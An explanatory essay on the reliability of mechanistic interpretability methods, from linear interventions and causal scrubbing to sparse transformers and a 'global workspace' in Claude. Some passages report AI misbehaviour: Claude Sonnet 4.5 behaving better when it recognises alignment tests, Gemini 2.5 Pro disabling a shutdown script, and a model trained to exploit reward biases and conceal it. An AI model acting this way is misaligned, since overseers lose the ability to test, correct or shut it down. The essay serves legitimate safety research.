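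The test becomes meaningful again if researchers assume beforehand how networks store information. They usually assume that a variable corresponds to a direction, so the translation must be linear. With only one hidden number, a linear translation can only rescale h, and copying part of it means copying all of it. If we copy h from the run on (0, 0) into the run on (1, 0), the network answers 0. According to account A, the note is "no" in both runs, so the answer should have stayed at 1. Account B fails in the same way if we copy h from (0, 1) into (0, 0).

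Sutter and colleagues found that the problem also arises in practice. They tested an algorithm that works out who received a gift by first noting the order of the names. With a complicated translation, the algorithm matched Pythia models with random weights 100% of the time, even though such models can't do the task. With a linear translation, the match was close to perfect only after the model was fully trained.

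Some features, such as the circles in the modular addition networks, aren't directions, so researchers who allow only linear translations may miss them. But if they allow any translation, they can find whatever they like. Sutter and colleagues admit that they can't formally justify preferring the linear result.

Another safeguard is to try the translation on new cases. When the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training, the complicated translation failed. The table above has the same weakness, because it covers only four inputs and can't be applied to a fifth, such as (0.5, 0.5).

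### A signal that the network never uses

A linear translation can also mislead by joining two unrelated directions, one that separates the inputs and another that controls the output (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, *Parasite Features*, 2026).

Suppose a model has a number g that is −3 for a man and 3 for a woman, and nothing later in the model uses it. Another number, s, is −1 for a singular subject and 1 for a plural one, and the model writes "is" if s is negative and "are" if it is positive. "The man next to the counter" gives (g, s) = (−3, −1), and "the woman next to the counter" gives (3, −1). The model correctly continues both with "is".

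Now a researcher tests the direction g + s, which is −4 for the man and 2 for the woman. Copying the woman's value into the man's run raises the sum by 6, adding 3 to each number and giving (0, 2). Since s is now positive, the model writes "are". The researcher's patch created this apparent link between women and plural verbs by changing s along with g.

Sutter and colleagues used a linear translation to find this false rule in a real Pythia model. That rule does little harm because nobody would believe it, but their other example is more worrying because it is plausible. Llama 3.1 8B gets over 99% of two-digit sums right, and they looked in it for a variable that records whether to carry a one. With the right translation, copying "no carry" from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81, and they found a translation that often produced such changes.

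However, deleting the two directions that the translation used lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Other components may have compensated, so this result alone isn't conclusive. The direction that separated sums with a carry from those without was also perpendicular to the one that changed the answer. The corresponding directions could align for a real feature, namely whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. Most tellingly, the researchers could use the same carry signal to shift answers by amounts other than 10.

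Researchers disagree about when such a result should be called an illusion. In 2023 Makelov and colleagues warned that a patch can combine a direction the later layers ignore with one that is normally inactive. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) answered in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that intuitive, desirable explanations can also meet the definition of an illusion, and attributed the practical examples to how Makelov's team had trained and evaluated its patches. Both points are compatible with the carry result. A patch that relies on an odd direction may still be faithful, but its success alone can't establish that.

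### How far the remedies go

Heap and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely compare their results with those for a random network. Like the control tasks for probes, this comparison takes little effort and can expose a method that would have found an explanation in any network. But it can't confirm that an explanation is true. The false rule about verbs, for example, depends on a verb-controlling direction that training produced, so the rule might well not appear in a random network and would then pass the test despite being false.

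Predicting the results of interventions that nobody has tried is a stronger test, as the microprocessor experiment suggested. This test revealed the flaw in the translation that worked only for familiar names. The test is stronger when the new cases differ more from the old ones. The carry translation also worked on sums held back from its training, because they were two-digit sums like those it was trained on.

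Researchers at Redwood Research proposed *causal scrubbing* in 2022 to test whether everything an explanation treats as irrelevant is in fact irrelevant. If an explanation implies that two inputs are equivalent for some component, researchers randomly copy that component's activations from one run into the other and check whether the network still performs as well.

Suppose somebody claims that the first hidden neuron of an exclusive-or network depends only on how many inputs are on. Then replacing its activation for (1, 0) with its activation for (0, 1) should not change the answer. In the counting network it doesn't, because both activations are 1. In the other network, the neuron's activation drops from 1 to 0 and the answer changes from 1 to 0, so the claim is false. But if we copy the activations of both hidden neurons at once, the answer stays at 1. The vaguer claim that the whole layer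 affects the answer only through the number of inputs that are on passes this test, and it is true. Causal scrubbing can therefore test an explanation only as precisely as somebody has stated it. It also usually measures average performance, so it can miss rare failures that a proof would have to cover.

Researchers can also test their methods on networks whose workings they already know, because they wrote the weights or planted the answer in the training data. The images with several objects are one example of a planted answer. Another is a thought experiment in *Parasite Features*, which adds a neuron for gender to a language model and connects it to nothing, so any method that finds a use for that neuron is wrong. But a planted mechanism may be much tidier than what training produces, so success on one doesn't guarantee success on an ordinary language model.

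Shared benchmarks give every method the same tasks and scoring, which makes it harder to publish only the successes. The carry variable came from one such benchmark, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (2025), which listed it as a plausible step in addition. Ordinary rotations of the activations failed to find it there. The only slightly more flexible translation that Sutter and colleagues used in 2026 did much better, but what it found was probably spurious. A benchmark that ranks methods only by how often their interventions succeed can therefore rank the wrong one highest. To prevent this, it would also need checks such as deleting the proposed feature, or tasks like the one about gender and verbs, where a good method should find nothing.

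### Can several explanations be right?

Several explanations of a network can all be correct if they describe its computation at different levels of detail. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, point out that people routinely describe computations this way. An engineer can truthfully say of the same program that it runs stochastic gradient descent, that it runs a version called Adam, or that it runs Adam with a certain learning rate.

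They give a similar example for a small network with four inputs. Two neurons in its first hidden layer are just like those in the exclusive-or network that has a separate neuron for each input. At a coarser level, the pair records whether its two inputs are equal. This description leaves out detail but correctly predicts what happens when somebody changes that record.

Some of the rival explanations that Méloux and colleagues counted may be compatible in this way. For example, "at least one input is on" and "both inputs are on" can both correctly describe a neuron that counts how many inputs are on, because they apply different cut-offs to the count. But Méloux and colleagues compared explanations with the same purpose and level of detail, so differences in level of detail can't account for all the rivals. Two explanations can also agree about the algorithm but disagree about which neurons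 carry it out. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that agreement under interventions doesn't by itself show where a network represents each variable.

Méloux and colleagues consider a more pragmatic answer, that it may not matter which explanation is true if each lets people predict and control the network. In physics, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe the world differently but make the same predictions. Explanations of networks seldom do. The Pizza, for example, does poorly on some sums that the Clock gets right. When two explanations predict different results from the same change, researchers can make the change and see which is wrong.

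## Do explained parts add up to an understood system?

Most successful explanations of networks cover one behaviour at a time, such as adding two numbers or choosing between two names. Someone deciding whether to trust a model needs to know about all its behaviour, including behaviour nobody has seen yet. The philosophers Kästner and Crook argue in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* that safety requires understanding how a trained system works as a whole, which a divide-and-conquer approach doesn't reveal. They want researchers to borrow the coordinated strategies that life scientists use to work out how an organism's parts are organised.

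One obstacle is that a chatbot has too many behaviours for anyone to list, let alone trace one by one. An attribution graph explains a model's response to a single prompt, and researchers found the graphs satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Behaviours also share parts of the network. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) points out that the same weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each. A correct account of what a weight does in arithmetic can therefore leave out most of what that weight does.

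Claims that a model *never* does something are the hardest to support. For example, the exclusive-or network that counts its inputs never outputs more than 1, whatever numbers it receives, including fractions and negative numbers. Suppose we add a third hidden neuron, h3 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 2), and add 100·h3 to the output. On all four ordinary inputs h3 is 0, so the network gives the same answers, removing h3 changes nothing, and the explanation of the other two neurons is still correct. But on the input (1.5, 1.5) the output is 3 − 4 + 100 = 99. You therefore have to check every neuron before you can promise that the output stays below 2, even though you can explain how the network computes exclusive-or without looking at h3.

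### A worm with a complete wiring diagram

The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had its complete wiring diagram since the 1980s. But people still argue about what the wiring does and why, as Henry (2026) points out in *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain*. Henry, an amateur AI researcher, thinks incomplete understanding is normal in a young field, for worms and language models alike, and he doesn't conclude from it that the worm is a black box.

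The worm shows that a full list of connections doesn't explain a nervous system, even a tiny one. But the comparison with neural networks fails in several ways. The worm's wiring diagram shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly one affects another, and its neurons also signal with chemicals that spread outside these connections. Biologists had something like a network's architecture without its weights, whereas researchers who hold a model's weights have both. These researchers can also repeat a run exactly and switch off any part, which nobody can do as cleanly in a living animal.

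In other respects the worm is the easier case. Its 302 neurons are practically the same in every individual, so biologists have named each one and can combine results from many laboratories. Two networks trained from different starting weights don't match neuron by neuron, and large models have billions of times as many weights as the worm has neurons. We therefore can't infer from the debate over the worm how hard a network is to understand once the data are complete. The microprocessor experiment is more relevant to that question, because Jonas and Kording had complete data and still learned little.

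### Too complex to summarise?

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, and Laura Hiscott argue in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that mechanistic interpretability rests on a mistake, because AI models are complex systems, in which huge numbers of parts interact through many weak connections. Meteorologists and psychologists study such systems through higher-level patterns. Meteorologists don't follow every molecule to predict the weather, and psychologists rarely explain what a person does neuron by neuron.

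Second, Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that anyone could reduce the behaviour of a leading model, whose weights take up terabytes, to a paragraph of less than a kilobyte. If that were possible, they say, the model itself could probably be far smaller. They quote the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could decide whether an image contains a pedestrian, people would have solved the problem long ago.

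This rules out a very short explanation, but few people need one. A terabyte is a billion times the size of a kilobyte, so an explanation could be far longer than a paragraph and still far shorter than the model. Much of a model's bulk may also be stored facts, which don't need a summary any more than a dictionary does. A network could also conceivably be far smaller. For example, the modular addition network uses 512 neurons for a job that a few lines of trigonometry describe.

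Hendrycks and Hiscott have a stronger argument when they say that summaries lose the edge cases. Much of a model's complexity deals with situations that no simple rule covers, and the risks are often in those situations. If a chatbot writes a billion replies a day and a short account of it correctly predicts 99.99% of them, the account still mispredicts 100,000 a day. A rare dangerous reply is more likely to be among those than among the routine ones.

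They also cite a study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model. After months of work, researchers identified a group of components that seemed to carry out one task, but those components did worse when the task's format changed slightly. So the researchers had explained only part of even that one behaviour.

Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer *representation engineering*, in which researchers look for meaning in patterns of activity across many neurons and adjust those patterns, for example to make a model more honest. They point out that models often behave much the same after losing entire layers, which suggests that the organisation matters more than any single component. But like probing, representation engineering starts from a concept the researcher has chosen, so a researcher who can strengthen honesty still doesn't know what else the model might do.

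*The limited upside of interpretability* argues from *computational irreducibility*, the property of a process whose outcome nobody can predict faster than by running it. If an advanced AI agent's interactions with its surroundings have this property, studying its internal data can't give a reliable shortcut, and the best way to find out what it will do is to run it in the same surroundings. The essay allows that a coarser model of the agent could still make robust predictions.

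Irreducibility would rule out exact forecasts but not every general claim. For example, we can't predict the order of the cards after a thorough shuffle, but we know that the deck still holds four aces. Nobody has found an equally simple guarantee for a claim such as "this model never deceives its users."

### Settling for part of the picture

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains why Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind gave up its aim of completely reverse-engineering networks. Sparse autoencoders still left large errors that showed no sign of disappearing, and self-repair made the results of interventions hard to interpret. Models also now reason at length in writing and use tools over many steps, with some randomness in each word, so explaining how a model chooses one word covers much less of what it does than it once did. Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision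 is "probably dead", according to a summary by Wiblin.

The team now picks a practical goal and measures progress on a *proxy task*, a test that researchers can run on today's models and that stands in for the real goal. Its main example comes from Anthropic's checks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. The model misbehaved in 0% of the company's usual alignment tests, apparently because it had become good at recognising tests. Researchers found a direction for this recognition by comparing a single pair of prompts, subtracted it from the activations, and saw the rate of misbehaviour rise to about 8%. They understood very little else about what was happening inside the model, but they had found that the 0% was misleading. (The 8% may not be the true rate either, since the change only partly removed the problem.)

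In another case, researchers didn't need to look inside the model to explain its behaviour. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of maths problems and had been told that it would be shut down before it finished. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown script, which looked like an attempt to protect itself. The researchers read its written reasoning and concluded that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, it always complied.

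Critics worry that researchers will pursue high scores instead of understanding. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that interpretability has to compete with methods that need fewer resources and never look inside a model, so only research that scores well survives. One reader of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that Newton and Darwin could hardly have said in advance how their theories would be useful. Nanda's team acknowledges part of the danger, noting that a lie detector could pass its test by catching only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now".

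But a proxy task can also test understanding directly. For example, researchers might have to predict which small change to a prompt will stop a model from deceiving people. The approach can't provide assurance about behaviour that nobody has designed a task for. The Sonnet result exposed one reason to distrust the tests, and there could be others.

### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao of OpenAI replied with *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), which keeps full understanding as the aim. He compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each experiment gives a small and possibly misleading clue, whereas a proper debugger can reveal at once that several of the programmer's assumptions were wrong. He also argues that developers have a better chance of noticing when a new kind of model will break a safety method if they know why the method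 works. Otherwise, they may find out only when it fails.

Gao also disputes the idea that ambitious research lacks a way to measure progress. Researchers can test descriptions of features by replacing real activations with predicted ones, as Tigges and colleagues did for neurons, and they can test circuits by causal scrubbing. He says every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests devised so far, so researchers have to use weaker ones for now. That leaves plenty of room to measure improvement, but it also shows that the goal is far away.

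A commenter on the essay questioned whether the goal makes sense, since no human can hold all the detail of a large AI model in mind. Gao might settle for a person who can answer any particular question if given enough time, but even one answer would require an argument that no hidden structure anywhere in the model invalidates it. The third neuron in the exclusive-or network poses the same problem. The commenter asked what would still separate the ambitious programme from the pragmatic one if researchers settled for answers that are only more reliable than before.

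Another reader, a mathematician, asked whether researchers might one day correctly explain a model's behavior on each small region of its possible inputs and still have no explanation of the model as a whole. Cammarata hopes instead that the whole will be easier to explain than a part.

Even on the commenter's account, the two programmes differ in their next steps. Gao would first explain a very small language model thoroughly, then apply what he learned to a larger one. Nanda's team would start from a problem in a current model and use the simplest method that works. Gao concedes that full understanding may be impossible, and Nanda's team calls pursuing it one bet among several and doesn't want that work to stop.

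### Networks trained to be readable

Researchers can try to train networks that are less tangled than those ordinary training produces. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand remained. A neuron in such a network has only a few connections, which makes training less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

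They then wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, and searched for the smallest circuit that could do each task. The circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Replacing everything outside a circuit with average activations didn't hurt performance on the task, but removing the circuit made performance much worse.

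One circuit of nine connections determines whether quoted text closes with a single or a double quotation mark. In the first layer, one neuron detects an opening mark of either kind, and a second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second, whose sign determines the answer.

Another decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the result over all the preceding text, and compares the average with a threshold. As an invented example, suppose the detector gives 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for anything else, and the threshold is 0.15. A nested list with two opening brackets in ten tokens has an average of 0.2, so the model closes two brackets. A flat list of the same length has an average of 0.1, so it closes one. But if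 the nested list grows to 20 tokens with no more opening brackets, its average also drops to 0.1, and the model should wrongly close only one.

Gao and colleagues tested this prediction on the whole model, not just the isolated circuit, and the model failed on long nested lists. They could also make it close two brackets after a flat list by putting an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment. Ordinary models of similar ability also failed on the long lists. An explanation that predicts new mistakes, even in other networks, is unlikely to be an artefact of the method.

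Still, these explain only single behaviours. The researchers interpreted only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. In the bracket circuit, the main components have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and components left out of the description have another 1,217. The researchers doubt that anyone could have traced the circuit without examples of the task.

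Some evidence goes beyond the circuits researchers chose to study. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained one at a time, which isn't true of ordinary models. Gao is more cautious in his essay, writing that randomly selected neurons and connections are generally much less readable than those in the published circuits.

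A sparse model this readable needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as an ordinary model of the same ability. The researchers also struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they don't expect the method to produce a leading model.

They hope to use sparse models to study ordinary ones instead. In an early experiment, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between the two sets of activations. When they changed the quotation-mark feature in the sparse model and applied the translated change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to choose the other mark. A similar change on a second task had a weaker effect.

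### A shared workspace

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which reports a finding about how a large model is organised. Its central idea comes from global workspace theory in neuroscience. The theory holds that the brain has many specialised systems that work separately and unconsciously, and that information becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning when it enters a small shared workspace that the other systems can use.

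The researchers looked for something similar by asking which activations make a model more likely to say a given word, either immediately or later. For each layer, they computed

J = average of ∂h_final/∂h
word scores = softmax(U·norm(J·h))

Here h is a token's vector at that layer, h_final is the last layer's vector at the same token or a later one, norm rescales a vector, and U holds the weights that turn a final vector into a score for each word. J measures how much a small change in h would typically change what the model goes on to output. It is an average over a thousand prompts, so if a pattern of activations raises the score of "spider" by 2 in one context but lowers it by 1 in two others, the effects cancel out. Only patterns that tend to promote the word across contexts remain. The researchers call the method the Jacobian lens and the space of patterns it finds the J-space.

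In Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), researchers changed these patterns in Claude. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, Claude answers 8. "Spider" appears in neither the question nor the answer, but it appears in the J-space. When the researchers replaced it with "ant", Claude answered 6. Replacing "France" with "China" changed Claude's answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency, so at least four different computations use the same representation.

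Other abilities don't depend on the J-space. The researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. Claude then said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez as an author who wrote in that language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. When the researchers deleted the most active contents of the J-space throughout, Claude still spoke fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero.

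These results bear on the whole system, unlike a circuit for quotation marks, because they describe a division of labour across many tasks and help predict which abilities will suffer when somebody interferes with the J-space. Nanda replicated some of them on an open model, so the evidence doesn't come only from Anthropic.

The description is coarse, though. The J-space accounts for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity, and knowing that the rest handles grammar and familiar facts doesn't explain how it does so. The lens can find only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its results are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers.

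The comparison with the brain also has limits, and *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) lists several. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the theory, note that the brain's workspace keeps information active through loops of neurons, which a transformer largely lacks. The J-space also seems to hold about 25 concepts at once, compared with three or four items in human working memory, although later analysis suggested that these concepts amount to only about six distinct ideas.

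### Searching for a planted goal

In 2025 Marks and colleagues tested whether people could discover a model's hidden objective. They trained a model to believe that the automatic judges used in its training had certain biases, such as favouring recipes that contain chocolate. The model learned to satisfy these biases and to hide that it was doing so. Teams that hadn't been told the objective then tried to find it, either by questioning the model from outside or by examining its internals as well. Because the organisers had planted the objective, they could check whether a team was right, which is impossible with a goal that a model acquired by accident. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* cites the exercise as a proxy task that does test understanding.

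Gurnee and colleagues later applied the Jacobian lens to the same model. They read the J-space just as the model began to reply to ordinary requests, such as "What is 17 times 23?" or one for a banana bread recipe. The words "reward" and "bias" regularly appeared among the 25 strongest words, even when the request had nothing to do with the planted biases. They never appeared in a comparison model without the hidden objective. The logit lens, an older method that doesn't correct for changes between layers, found neither word.

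This is good evidence that a concealed goal can leave a trace in the model's internals even when its replies look normal. But the researchers already knew the goal, so they knew which two words to count. Someone who didn't know it would have had to notice those words in a list that also contained "ai", "chat", "assistant" and "bot".

A search that finds nothing is also much harder to interpret than one that succeeds. The model might have no hidden goal, or it might have one that no single word expresses or that works outside the J-space. Even a team that finds the planted goal can't tell from that whether training produced another that nobody planted.
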